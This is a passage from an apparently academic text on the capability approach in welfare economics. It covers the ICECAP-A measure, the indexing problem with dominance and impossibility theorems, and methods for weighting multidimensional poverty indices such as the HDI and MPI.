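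Adding the values up assumes that each attribute contributes the same amount regardless of the person's levels on the others, which Flynn and colleagues could not test with their design. This assumption is doubtful in extreme cases, since a person with no food gets little from her other capabilities. The scores also average over disagreement among respondents, whom the model divided into a group of 216 who cared most about attachment and a group of 197 who cared most about stability. Lonelier people tended to give attachment less weight, perhaps because they had adapted to being without it or had never wanted it much.

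The values come from the public's choices, which are only one of several possible sources of weights. Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues (2016) report in *Applying the Capability Approach in Health Economic Evaluations* that the developers favour the method because it need not rely on preferences, as respondents never choose between two whole lives. But respondents still say what they find best and worst, so the distinction is weak and the weights may reflect much of what a welfarist would measure.

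### Do people report what they can do?

Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues asked 34 people to think aloud as they filled in ICECAP-A. Of the 170 answers, six contained an error and people visibly struggled with another ten. Of the 204 answers to EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, 12 contained an error and people struggled with three. Many participants clearly understood that the ICECAP-A questions were about what was possible. One said she could have a lot of friendship but was choosy about company. The word "can" in the question on attachment puzzled others, and one of them decided to report how much love and friendship he actually had. A pensioner found it awkward to say whether he could still achieve and progress.

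Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) found in *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* that people who answered the ICECAP-A questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, gave moderately consistent answers, though somewhat less consistent than their answers about health. *The validity and responsiveness of the ICECAP-A capability-well-being measure* reports that, in a study of women with urinary symptoms, ICECAP-A scores showed 20 of 22 expected correlations with a symptom questionnaire. These results suggest that ICECAP-A measures something important about how people's lives are going, but they are weak evidence that it measures opportunities, because achieved functionings would produce similar correlations.

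Al-Janabi's 2017 survey used a modified ICECAP-A to ask 943 relatives of people who had had meningitis both what they were able to do (capability) and what they actually did (functioning). The two levels were the same in 86% of the paired answers. Capability was higher in 12%, nearly always by one level, and functioning was higher in 2%, which should be impossible. Among those who answered every question, 34% reported more capability than functioning in at least one part of life, most often in achievement.

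The high rate of agreement may mean that people usually do about as much as they can in areas this broad, or that they find it hard to tell the two questions apart. But the answers differed systematically, with reported capability varying more with education and functioning varying more with health. A government might therefore give more weight to illness if it allocated money by functionings, and more to poor schooling if it used capabilities.

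The wording and the values may not suit other countries either. Researchers who adapted ICECAP-A for China replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness". A study of parents there, *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, used the British values because no Chinese ones existed.

### Years of sufficient capability

An ICECAP-A score describes one moment. Multiplying it by time gives *years of full capability*, so two years at 0.5 count as one. This resembles the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to combine length of life with health. But zero in a QALY means a state as bad as being dead, while zero in ICECAP-A means having no capability. A dead person has no capability, but a living person who scores zero need not be in a state as bad as death.

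Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues proposed counting *years of sufficient capability* instead, so that only improvements up to a threshold matter. With the threshold at level 3 on every attribute, the calculation has three steps:

1. Replace every level 4 in the person's state with a 3.
2. Add up the values and divide by 0.8493, the score of state 33333, so that a person with enough of everything scores 1.
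3. Multiply by the number of years spent in that state.

The person's move from 21231 to 43342 raises their score on this scale from 0.3735 to 0.9003. If the improvement lasts a year, it is worth 0.53 years of sufficient capability, compared with 0.50 years of full capability.

The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Mitchell and colleagues imagined two equally expensive treatments, each given to 100 patients. Treatment A mostly improves the independence of people who already have some, while treatment B improves attachment, often for people who have none. They assumed that A improves health twice as much as B.

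| Average gain per patient over a year | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Full capability | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Sufficient capability, threshold 33333 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sufficient capability, threshold 22222 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Mitchell and colleagues chose both thresholds only for illustration. In *Using deliberative methods to establish a sufficient state of capability well-being*, Kinghorn (2019) asked 62 members of the public in the English West Midlands where the threshold should be. For each level of each attribute, they considered whether society could leave a person there without help. They wanted to avoid leaving people in a morally indefensible state, but also to avoid government intrusion and preserve incentives for self-help. They settled on 33333. *Eliciting a monetary threshold for a year of sufficient capability* (Kinghorn and Afentou, 2021) describes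 later workshops in which members of the public valued a year of sufficient capability at £33,500.

Trials now use the measure. Band, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*, tested a scheme that helped lonely adults map their social networks and find local activities. After six months, the scheme made no detectable difference to years of sufficient capability, years of full capability or QALYs. One would expect this if the scheme supplied information but not opportunities, and the researchers did find that many participants had few activities nearby or had trouble with transport or the cost.

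Years of sufficient capability has two weaknesses as a measure of what people lose. First, it records no loss when someone falls from complete independence to independence in many things, because both levels count as sufficient. Second, sufficiency in other attributes can still make up for a shortfall in one, even though a surplus above the threshold cannot. Someone with no love, friendship or support scores 0.75 if everything else is sufficient, which Nussbaum would regard as hiding the problem.

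### When achieved functionings are enough

For severe deprivation, the difference between opportunity and achievement often matters little, because few people turn down enough food or clean water. Let *p* be the share of a population who lack some opportunity, and *r* the share of the others who have it but decline it. Among people without the functioning, the share who lack the opportunity is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

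If a fifth of the population cannot get enough food, and one in a hundred of the rest choose to go without, then 96% of underfed people (0.2/0.208) are unable to get enough food. A researcher who treats every underfed person as deprived will seldom be wrong. If a fifth cannot get to a polling station and 40% of the rest prefer not to vote, only 38% of non-voters are unable to get to one, so counting non-voters is a poor way to measure who is able to vote.

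The shortcut becomes less reliable as a deprivation becomes rare. In a rich country where one person in 200 cannot get enough food and one in 100 of the others declines it, only a third of underfed people lack the opportunity to eat enough. Researchers there have more reason to ask why someone is underfed. The formula also relies on reported refusals being free choices. If women stay out of paid work because their families would punish them for taking it, they belong in *p*, the share who lack the opportunity, even if they tell an interviewer that they chose to stay at home.

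For young children, a comparison should measure nourishment and health themselves, because an infant, unlike an adult, cannot decide to fast. If her parents refuse her food or medicine, their refusal is an obstacle she faces, much as a lack of shops or clinics would be.

This changes as children grow up and start to make their own decisions. What they do now also affects what they will be able to do later. *Challenges in developing capability measures for children and young people* (Mitchell, Husbands and colleagues, 2021) discusses whether a measure should cover only a child's present well-being or her future opportunities too. A nine-year-old who leaves school to work may be well fed and cheerful. Recording her present functionings would show the missed lessons, but not the jobs that will be closed to her at twenty.

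## Ranking people who are worse off in different ways

A nine-year-old who has left school to work may be better fed than a classmate who stayed. Even with perfect measurements of both children's nourishment and schooling, we could not tell which of them is worse off. The *indexing problem* is that ranking two people when each is behind the other in some dimension requires a view about how much each dimension matters.

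When Sen introduced basic capabilities in 1979, he compared the problem of combining them to the one Rawls faced with primary goods. He expected people's preferences to be similar enough to settle some comparisons, and thought a society's conventions about what is important would have to settle others. Any application would therefore depend on the culture, especially in how it weighted different capabilities.

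Rawls hoped to limit the problem of weighting different goods. Fleurbaey (2006) recounts in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* that Rawls suggested only the least advantaged group's goods need weights, because people in better positions frequently have more of every good that is unequally distributed. The economist Kenneth Arrow was sceptical, writing in 1973 that if there is more than one primary good, weighing them against each other is in principle as difficult as comparing people's utilities, which Rawls had set out to avoid.

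### Dominance and the intersection approach

Rawls's suggestion relies on *dominance*. One person dominates another if she does at least as well in every dimension and better in at least one. Anyone who gives every dimension positive weight will rank her higher, so people don't have to agree on the weights. Sen pointed out in 1985 that we can make these rankings as soon as we have decided which functionings are valuable. This works only if more of each functioning is always better. If people value a functioning in some cases and want to avoid it in others, having more of it does not show that someone is better off.

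Dominance gives only a *partial ordering*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. The share of unranked pairs grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If people's positions in different dimensions were unrelated and nobody tied, one person would dominate the other in half of all pairs if there were two dimensions, but in only one pair in 512 if there were ten, as on Nussbaum's list. Dominance is more common than this when the same people tend to be deprived in several dimensions.

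Sen's *intersection approach* fills some of the gaps. Instead of settling on exact weights, we accept a range of them, and rank one person above another only where all the acceptable weightings agree. Suppose five people have scores out of ten for health and schooling:

| | Health | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 9 | 6 |
| Dev | 5 | 8 |
| Emma | 8 | 3 |
| Farid | 3 | 7 |
| Grace | 2 | 2 |

Let *w* be the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on schooling. Emma's total is 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) and Farid's is 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*), so Emma is ahead if *w* is above 4/9 and Farid is ahead if it is below. If the acceptable weights include values on both sides of 4/9, the two stay unranked. The same calculation for all ten pairs gives these results:

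| Acceptable weights on health | Unranked pairs | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | Emma and Farid |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 | Also Carla and Dev, Dev and Emma |
| Anything between 0 and 1 | 4 | Also Carla and Farid |

In the last row we accept every positive weighting, so we can rank pairs only by dominance. This still ranks six of the ten pairs and puts Grace below everyone else. Sen therefore saw no need to choose between exact weights and none at all. We can begin with wide ranges of weights and rank more pairs as we narrow them.

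### Ann and Ben

One reason to accept a range of weights is that people have different priorities. This suggests a second principle alongside dominance. Ann's own considered priorities should decide which of two situations is better for her. The two principles contradict each other, even though we use dominance to compare one person with another and Ann's priorities to compare her own possible situations.

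Suppose Ann gives health three times the weight of schooling, so that she values a situation at 3*h* + *s*, while Ben values one at *h* + 3*s*. Each has two possible situations, written as (health, schooling):

| Person | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (3*h* + *s*) | (5, 5), total 20 | (6.5, 0.5), total 20 |
| Ben (*h* + 3*s*) | (4, 4), total 16 | (7, 3), total 16 |

Now follow the two principles:

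1. Ann with (5, 5) is better off than Ben with (4, 4), because she has more of both.
2. Ben is equally well off with (4, 4) and (7, 3), by his own priorities.
3. Ben with (7, 3) is better off than Ann with (6.5, 0.5), because he has more of both.
4. Ann is equally well off with (6.5, 0.5) and (5, 5), by her own priorities.

So Ann with (5, 5) is better off than Ann with (5, 5), which is absurd. We never compared her 20 with his 16. We used the totals only to find situations that each person regards as equally good. The contradiction doesn't depend on the ties either. If Ben's first situation is (4.1, 4.1) and Ann's second is (6.6, 0.6), each of the four steps goes from a better position to a worse one, and we still end where we started.

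Leaving some pairs unranked does not help by itself, because the two principles require all four of these judgements and at least one judgement must be rejected.

In *Liberal Resourcism*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013) think dominance is at fault. They imagine one person who has 100 oranges and one apple but cares almost exclusively for apples, and another who has 99 oranges and no apples and cares almost exclusively for oranges. The first person dominates because she has more of both fruits, but she has hardly any of what she wants, while the second has plenty. Calling the first person better off means judging both people by the orange-lover's priorities.

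The example is persuasive for fruit but less so for basic capabilities, because we may have reason to say that someone who can neither read nor walk is badly off whatever she cares about.

### How general the conflict is

Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that the conflict does not depend on particular numbers. They speak of "resources", but define these broadly enough to include capabilities. No ranking can meet all four of the following conditions:

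1. Anyone who has more of every resource than another person is at least as well off.
2. There can be two people and two bundles of resources such that one person is better off with the first bundle and the other with the second.
3. A chain of "at least as well off" judgements cannot return to its starting point if any step in it is "better off".
4. If someone is better off with one bundle than with another, this stays true after small enough changes to both.

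The fourth condition excludes views on which the slightest gain in health outweighs any loss of schooling. Tungodden and Vallentyne do not assume that everyone can be ranked, or that one person's wellbeing can be compared with another's.

Fleurbaey worked out how much people must agree for the conflict to disappear. He assumed that their preferences are continuous, that they always prefer more to less, and that they do not prefer extremes to mixtures. Suppose we use dominance to compare people within some region of possible bundles and also respect each person's preferences. Leaving aside regions that consist of a few scattered points, the two are consistent only if everyone ranks every pair of bundles in the region the same way, so agreeing that more is better is not enough.

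Earlier results concerned whole allocations of goods. *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) considers two principles. The first is a weak form of the *Pareto principle*, which says that one allocation is better than another if everyone prefers it. The second is a mild form of egalitarianism. If one person has at least as much of every good as another, and more of some, moving goods from that person to the other does not make things worse, so long as it does not reverse their positions. The paper again assumes that preferences are continuous and convex, and that people prefer more to less.

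Fleurbaey and Trannoy proved that the principles conflict whenever two people in the population have different preferences. The ranking of allocations can leave some pairs unranked. It only has to be transitive, meaning that if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.

Ann and Ben also illustrate this if the numbers now stand for units of medical care and tuition, which we can move between the two people, and their priorities stay the same.

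| Allocation | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | (6, 2) | (6, 6) | 20 | 24 |
| *Q* | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | 22 | 18 |
| *R* | (6, 6) | (2, 6) | 24 | 20 |
| *S* | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | 18 | 22 |

Moving two units of tuition from Ben to Ann turns *P* into *Q*, so *Q* is at least as good as *P*. Moving two units of care from Ann to Ben turns *R* into *S*, so *S* is at least as good as *R*. But Ann and Ben both prefer *P* to *S* and *R* to *Q*. The ranking is therefore circular again, with *Q* ≽ *P* ≻ *S* ≽ *R* ≻ *Q*.

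Fleurbaey and Trannoy showed that a ranking can still satisfy both principles when there are only two people and the total of each good is fixed. The totals differ in this example, since *P* and *Q* contain more care and less tuition in total than *R* and *S*. With three or more people, the principles conflict for some sets of preferences even when the totals are fixed.

Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, applied this line of argument to Sen and showed that the intersection approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. Their version and Fleurbaey and Trannoy's both assume a preference for equality, which a defender of dominance need not share, but Fleurbaey's later theorem does not.

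Defenders of the capability approach have two replies. The first is that these results concern what people have, while the approach compares what they could have. But Fleurbaey extended his theorem to sets of options. One set dominates another if, for every option in the second, the first contains an option with more of everything. If Ann can reach any combination up to (5, 5), and Ben any combination up to (4, 4), her set dominates his. The other steps also carry over, so the same circle appears. Fleurbaey accepts that a badly composed set may be less of a problem than a badly composed bundle, because it still leaves some choice, but he sees no reason to deny people a say in what their options contain.

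The second reply is that Sen rejects the Pareto principle anyway. But he objects to its reliance on utilities, which he distinguishes from a person's own evaluation of her life. Under the argument, Ann's and Ben's totals can still express what they value after careful reflection.

### What each solution costs

One solution is to apply the same weights to everyone. If health and schooling count equally, Ann scores 10 with (5, 5) and 7 with (6.5, 0.5), while Ben scores 8 with (4, 4) and 10 with (7, 3). This ranking is consistent and agrees with dominance. However, it counts Ann's move to (6.5, 0.5) as a substantial loss, even though she does not think she has lost anything.

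This is one side of a dilemma that the philosopher Richard Arneson posed for Rawls in 1990. If an index gives everyone's goods the same weights, it imposes somebody's idea of a good life on people who do not share it. If the weights depend on each person's preferences instead, the index seems to become a measure of preference satisfaction, which Rawls had rejected. Arneson was criticizing the use of primary goods, but the same dilemma applies to an index of capabilities.

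Sen's 1985 lectures suggest a partial answer. He distinguished *standard-evaluation*, which ranks people by values widely accepted in their society, from *self-evaluation*, in which a person uses her own values to rank her position against other people's. In his view, these answer different questions, and neither is better in general. Someone studying poverty will usually want standard-evaluation. Each ranking is consistent, but only because it applies one set of values to everybody. By Ann's values, for example, Ben gains a good deal when he moves from (4, 4) to (7, 3), though he disagrees.

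Sometimes we may be right to set preferences aside. Fleurbaey and Trannoy mention the black market in kidneys, where we can learn how little money would persuade very poor people to sell one. Most of us would not want to use that information to judge how well off those people are. Fleurbaey and Trannoy add that dominance is still useful where nobody has reliable information about preferences.

Another solution is to apply dominance only when the gap between two people is large. The circle above relies on narrow margins, such as 5 against 4. For any given pair of health and schooling scores, Ann's total is between a third of Ben's and three times his. If one of them has more than three times as much of both health and schooling as the other, that person's own total must therefore be higher. Limiting dominance to gaps of this size prevents a circle because every comparison then agrees with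 the order of the two people's own totals. The required gap depends on how much people's priorities differ, and the calculation assumes scales with a meaningful zero and values that add up as Ann's and Ben's do. We also can no longer rank people who are moderately far apart.

Fleurbaey prefers to apply dominance only along a single line of bundles and to use people's preferences for all other comparisons. For example, the line could be the bundles in which health and schooling are equal. Ann considers both of her situations just as good as (5, 5), and Ben considers both of his just as good as (4, 4), so Ann is better off in every comparison between them, even when she has (6.5, 0.5) and he has more of both at (7, 3). Equivalent income works similarly. It is the income that a person would find just as good as her present situation if her health and other circumstances were at a fixed reference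 level.

Fleurbaey offers this as a way out of Arneson's dilemma. The index follows each person's preferences, but it does not compare how satisfied people are. We need to know how Ann ranks her situation against bundles on the line, which is more information than her level of satisfaction with what she has.

However, somebody must choose the line, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose we use bundles with three times as much health as schooling. Ann's situations are then equivalent to (6, 2) and Ben's to (8, 2.67), so Ben is better off in every comparison, even when he has (4, 4) and she has (5, 5). Tungodden and Vallentyne object that any single reference bundle will suit some people's priorities better than others'.

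The remaining option is to leave more situations unranked, but we have to choose the right ones. We could use dominance alone. That ranking is consistent, but it leaves Ann's situations unranked even where she has a clear and well-considered view of which is better for her. Or we could follow each person's own priorities and use dominance only between people who share the same priorities. Tungodden and Vallentyne regard this as the minimum that a theory of this kind should accept, and admit that it leaves the ranking radically incomplete.

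Tungodden and Vallentyne would extend the method to people whose priorities are mirror images, as Ann's and Ben's are, since schooling matters to him just as health matters to her. This puts Ann ahead, because 20 then means the same for her as it would for him. But few people are likely to have priorities that match so neatly, and they found no satisfactory way to extend the method further.

| Method | Ann (5, 5) or Ben (4, 4) | Ann (6.5, 0.5) or Ben (7, 3) | Ann (5, 5) or Ann (6.5, 0.5) |
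|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for everyone | Ann | Ben | (5, 5) |
| Line with equal health and schooling | Ann | Ann | Equal |
| Line with three times as much health | Ben | Ben | Equal |
| Dominance alone | Ann | Ben | Unranked |
| Dominance only with shared priorities | Unranked | Unranked | Equal |

Tungodden and Vallentyne conclude that the standard capability approach must be rejected. Their conclusion follows only if a person's own ranking must always decide which situation is better for her. Someone who identifies severe deprivation by public standards can reject this premise, as long as they admit that their ranking may conflict with the priorities of the people they rank. The premise is harder to reject when the question is whether a change made a particular person's life better or worse.

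### Is a partial ranking enough?

Sen accepted that a ranking might leave some comparisons undecided. "There is no great failure in the inability to babble," he said in 1985. He thought that dominance could settle many comparisons that matter, such as those between the very rich and the very poor, or between two periods if conditions improved in every respect from one to the next. Where nourishment has improved and housing has got worse, it may be more useful to know both facts than to have a single verdict.

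Like Rawls, the philosopher Thomas Pogge wanted a public standard of justice. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002), he argued that capability theorists had not produced one that could compete with measures based on resources. Such a standard has to cover the difficult cases, because governments must include them in their budgets.

Pogge also objected to ranking people's natural endowments as better or worse overall. He argued that we can usually regard human differences as horizontal, or unranked, since one person is stronger and another more musical. In his view, if we compensate people for poor endowments, we have to treat these differences as vertical, or ranked, and tell some people that their endowments are inferior.

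A partial ranking reduces the second problem, because it places one person below another only when that order holds under every acceptable weighting. But it makes the first problem worse, because the more often we decline to rank people, the less we can help a government that has to divide money between them.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a council accepts weights on health between 0.4 and 0.6, and has places on a support programme for the worst off of the five people in the earlier table. With one place, it should choose Grace. With three, it should choose Grace, Emma and Farid, and their order makes no difference. With two, it should choose Grace, but the ranking doesn't settle whether Emma or Farid should get the other place. The council could narrow the range of weights, ask which of the two the programme would help more, or draw lots.

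## Setting the weights

The council could find out whether Emma or Farid is worse off by narrowing the range of weights, but it would first need to know what a weight means. In most indices, a weight is one part of a rate of exchange, which determines how much schooling makes up for a given loss of health. People usually take a weight to be the importance of a dimension.

### What a weight means

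Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, show that many of the indices economists use are versions of one formula. The analyst first turns each achievement *x*ⱼ, such as years of schooling, into a score *s*ⱼ on a common scale. The index *I* is then a weighted mean of the scores:

*I*ᵝ = *w*₁*s*₁ᵝ + *w*₂*s*₂ᵝ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘᵝ

The weights add up to 1. The parameter *β* controls how far a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another. If *β* is 1, the index is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of *β* put more emphasis on a person's low scores. As *β* approaches 0, the index becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores. As *β* approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score counts.

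To find the rate of exchange, suppose someone gains a small amount d*x*₁ of the first achievement and loses just enough of the second, d*x*₂, to leave the index unchanged. The gain and the loss must cancel out:

*w*₁ *s*₁ᵝ⁻¹ *s*₁′ d*x*₁ = *w*₂ *s*₂ᵝ⁻¹ *s*₂′ d*x*₂

Here *s*₁′ and *s*₂′ are the amounts by which each score rises per unit of achievement. Rearranging gives

d*x*₂/d*x*₁ = (*w*₁/*w*₂) × (*s*₁′/*s*₂′) × (*s*₂/*s*₁)¹⁻ᵝ

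The rate therefore depends on the weights, on the scaling and, unless *β* is 1, on the person's present scores.

Emma scored 8 for health and 3 for schooling, and Farid scored 3 and 7. Suppose 20 years of schooling earns the full 10 points, so that Emma has had 6 years and Farid 14. With equal weights and *β* = 1, Emma averages 5.5 and Farid 5, so Farid gets the council's second place. If an official decides instead that 15 years should earn full marks, Emma's schooling score rises to 4 and Farid's to 9.3. Their averages become 6.0 and 6.2, so Emma gets the place. The weights are still equal, but a point of health is now worth one and a half years of schooling instead of two.

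A geometric mean would have avoided this reversal, because the new scale multiplies both schooling scores by the same factor. But with a geometric mean, the rate of exchange between health and schooling differs from person to person. On the original scores, a point of health is worth 3/8 of a point of schooling for Emma, who has plenty of health, and 7/3 points for Farid, who has little.

A weight can measure importance alone if we treat the dimensions like votes and compare two people by adding up the weights of the dimensions in which each is ahead. If health had a weight of 0.6, Emma would rank above Farid however small her lead in health and however large his in schooling. This method produces only a ranking, and Decancq and Lugo knew of nobody who had used it to measure poverty or wellbeing.

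### Weights from the data

Some analysts try to avoid value judgements by calculating weights from the distribution of achievements. The simplest method gives more weight to rarer deprivations, on the theory that people feel a lack more keenly when most others don't share it. In their 1988 version, the economists Desai and Shah set each weight according to the share of the population who are not deprived in that dimension. This sensibly gives almost no weight to lacking luxuries that few people have, such as caviar. But if a drought cuts the share of people with clean water from 90% to 40%, the weight on water falls by more than half, even though more people now lack it.

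Principal component analysis, a more elaborate method, replaces the original indicators with uncorrelated combinations of them, and analysts usually take the weights from the combination that accounts for most of the variation. They hope to avoid counting the same thing twice when indicators overlap. However, the method gives little weight to indicators that are unrelated to the rest. Suppose income and schooling have a correlation of 0.8 and safety from violence is unrelated to either. If all three are standardised, the first component gives income and schooling equal weight and safety none, even though people can be rich and educated but still in danger, which is a good reason to measure safety separately. The weights also change whenever the data do, which makes it hard to compare one year with another.

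A third method, called "benefit of the doubt", chooses for each person the weights that make her score as high as possible. Emma would be scored only on health and Farid only on schooling, giving them 8 and 7. Farid's poor health would then not count in the comparison. Analysts can prevent this by setting a minimum weight for each dimension, but the minimum depends on their own judgement. A person may also do well in a dimension she doesn't value much, because it came easily to her.

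Decancq and Lugo object to all of these methods on the ground, familiar from David Hume, that we cannot derive what ought to be the case from facts alone. Data on how many people lack schooling do not show how much health would make up for a lack of schooling.

### Weights from analysts, experts and prices

Equal weights are the most common choice. Some researchers defend them because they think the dimensions matter equally, others because they have no good basis for anything else. The second defence fails, because equal weights also imply particular rates of exchange between dimensions.

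Two measures can weight their dimensions equally and still give the same deprivation different weights. The World Bank's poverty measure gives money, education and basic infrastructure a third of the weight each (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure*, 2026). The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) does the same with health, education and living standards (UNDP, *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, 2026). A lack of electricity has a weight of 1/9 in the World Bank's measure, where it shares a dimension with two other indicators, and 1/18 in the MPI, where it shares one with five. Because income has its own dimension in the World Bank's measure, anyone living on less than $3.00 a day counts as poor under that measure, whatever else they have.

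The only way to avoid setting a rate of exchange between dimensions is to keep them separate. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, largely takes this approach, with 31 separate indicators.

Analysts can also consult experts. In one method, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the dimensions, and the analyst takes the median or average. In another, experts compare the dimensions two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Decancq and Lugo mention an index of active citizenship that relied on 27 experts, and a German study of air pollution in which 400 experts from very different backgrounds gave consistent answers. The results depend on who counts as an expert, and the people whose lives are being compared may disagree with them. Experts who judge the "importance" of health and schooling without knowing the scales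 used to measure them also haven't said how much of one they would trade for the other.

Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to rate the components of UNDP's Human Development Index. The average weights did not differ significantly from equal ones, though Chowdhury and Squire had described equal weighting as "universally considered to be wrong".

Public deliberation would give the people concerned more say. It fits Sen's view that the choice of capabilities should be open to public reasoning. Participants could examine the rates of exchange and revise the weights if they found those rates unacceptable. But someone still has to choose the participants and decide what to do if they disagree.

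Economists can also derive weights from prices, using estimates of what people will pay for a longer life or what an extra year of schooling adds to earnings. This produces real rates of exchange. However, what people pay depends on what they can afford, so a poor person's years of life may be valued less only because she is poor. Foster and Sen argued that such prices are unsuited to comparing wellbeing because nobody constructed them for that purpose.

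### Weights from the people concerned

Researchers can set weights by asking people directly, which combines facts about a population with its members' own values. In Britain, Mack and Lansley asked people which items every adult should be able to afford, and counted an item as a necessity if at least half of respondents chose it. The Swedish researcher Halleröd used the percentage who chose each item as its weight. In the Maldives, survey respondents ranked the dimensions of their standard of living, and researchers converted the ranks into weights and averaged them.

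A Belgian study found that respondents could distinguish reasonably well between necessities and things they owned. Averaging people's answers is a more serious problem than any confusion between the two. If half of a population would put all the weight on health and the other half on schooling, the average is an equal weighting that nobody supports. People's answers may also reflect adaptation to their circumstances. For example, lonely respondents to the ICECAP-A valuation survey gave less weight to love and friendship.

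Another method infers weights from how satisfied people are with their lives. The analyst estimates

*Y* = *δ*₁*s*₁ + *δ*₂*s*₂ + … + *δ*ₘ*s*ₘ + *e*

where *Y* is a person's reported satisfaction and *e* is whatever the dimensions do not explain. The coefficients *δ* serve as the weights, and the analyst discards *e*. The economist Erik Schokkaert defends this as a way to learn from people's satisfaction without adopting welfarism. If Sen's contented disabled man is cheerful because of his sunny disposition, his cheerfulness goes into *e* and does not raise his score.

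This works only if his contentment is unusual. If most people who lack mobility learn to be satisfied without it, the estimated coefficient on mobility will be small, and the index will understate the loss for all of them. The estimates are also imprecise when the dimensions are closely correlated. Someone must also decide which influences on satisfaction are part of a good life and which, perhaps including religious belief, the analyst should only control for.

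Decancq and Lugo conclude that the best test of any set of weights is whether the resulting rates of exchange are reasonable.

### What the Human Development Index pays for a year of life

The Human Development Index (HDI), which Haq and Sen designed for UNDP, gives equal weight to life expectancy, education and income. Until 2010 it was the ordinary average of the three scores, so a rise in one could offset a fall in another at a fixed rate. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean to make the dimensions less interchangeable.

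Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index constant if its life expectancy fell by a year. We can derive the formula from the general rate of exchange. Let *l* be life expectancy and *y* income per person, and suppose their scores run from *l*₀ to *l*₁ and from *y*₀ to *y*₁. The income score uses the logarithm of income. The value of a year of life is then

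- *y* × ln(*y*₁/*y*₀) / (*l*₁ − *l*₀) with the ordinary average
- *y* × ln(*y*/*y*₀) / (*l* − *l*₀) with the geometric mean

A year of life is worth the same share of income in every country under the ordinary average, but under the geometric mean that share shrinks towards zero as a country's income approaches the floor *y*₀. This is because the country's income score is then so low that a tiny rise in income raises the index a lot.

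Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, was very close to the floor. Ravallion found that the new index valued a year of life there at $0.51, less than 0.3% of average income. A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' lives by a year and raised their incomes by 52 cents a year would have counted as human development. A year of life was valued at $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000, roughly a tenth of income, in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

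Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new index valued extra schooling too highly, at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodríguez, who had worked on the new index, defended it. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez said that these rates of exchange were irrelevant to the HDI and that even calculating them was "incorrect". Ravallion found this puzzling, since Rodríguez also agreed that the old index was deficient because its rates were constant. If constant rates were a good reason to change the index, then the rates must also be relevant to judging the new one.

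A better defence is that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a low dollar value need not mean that the index treats poor people's lives as less important. This is a reasonable defence of the old HDI, in which an extra year of life expectancy raised every country's index by the same amount. It doesn't work for the new HDI, which uses the geometric mean. An extra year now raises the index by *I*/(3(*l* − *l*₀)), so the index rises less for a country with low income and poor schooling.

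Ravallion proposed a different index with more plausible rates of exchange. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that its rates were indeed more sensible than the HDI's, but that the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. He looked for the assumptions responsible for the HDI's rates and for the other index's rankings so that he could build an index without them.

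### When different weights change the ranking

The choice of weights matters more when reasonable weights give different rankings, and sometimes the rankings are very different. A 1987 study scored 329 American metropolitan areas on climate, health, security, economic performance and similar criteria. Depending on the weights, 134 areas could come first and 150 could come last, with 59 areas in both groups.

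Rankings of countries by the global MPI are much more stable. In *Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2022) tested the 2018 version on 104 countries by giving each dimension in turn half of the weight and the other two a quarter each. About 90% of the pairs of countries with clearly different levels of poverty under equal weights kept the same order under all three alternatives.

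| Region | Countries | Clearly different pairs | Pairs that kept their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab States | 13 | 73 | 96% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 39 | 687 | 84% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 20 | 163 | 80% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 14 | 69 | 77% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 11 | 50 | 76% |
| South Asia | 7 | 21 | 67% |
| All developing regions | 104 | 5,072 | 90% |

The overall figure is higher than most regional figures because it includes many easy comparisons between very poor countries and much richer ones in other regions. Among pairs in the same region, 83% kept their order. The authors help produce the index, but their regional results clearly show its limits. Weights matter less when the same places do badly in every dimension, which is common with severe poverty but not with the climate and economy of American cities.

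Gallegos and colleagues (2017) criticise tests of this kind for trying only a few alternatives, usually arbitrary ones. They propose conditions that guarantee a ranking holds for every choice of weights, but fewer pairs are likely to meet these conditions than to pass the tests.

Stable rankings of countries also do not show that the index picks out the same people. To see why, we need only know that a household counts as poor in the MPI if its deprivations have a combined weight of at least one third. Take two households:

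| Household's deprivations | Equal weights | Living standards 45%, others 27.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition and school attendance | 0.333 (poor) | 0.275 (not poor) |
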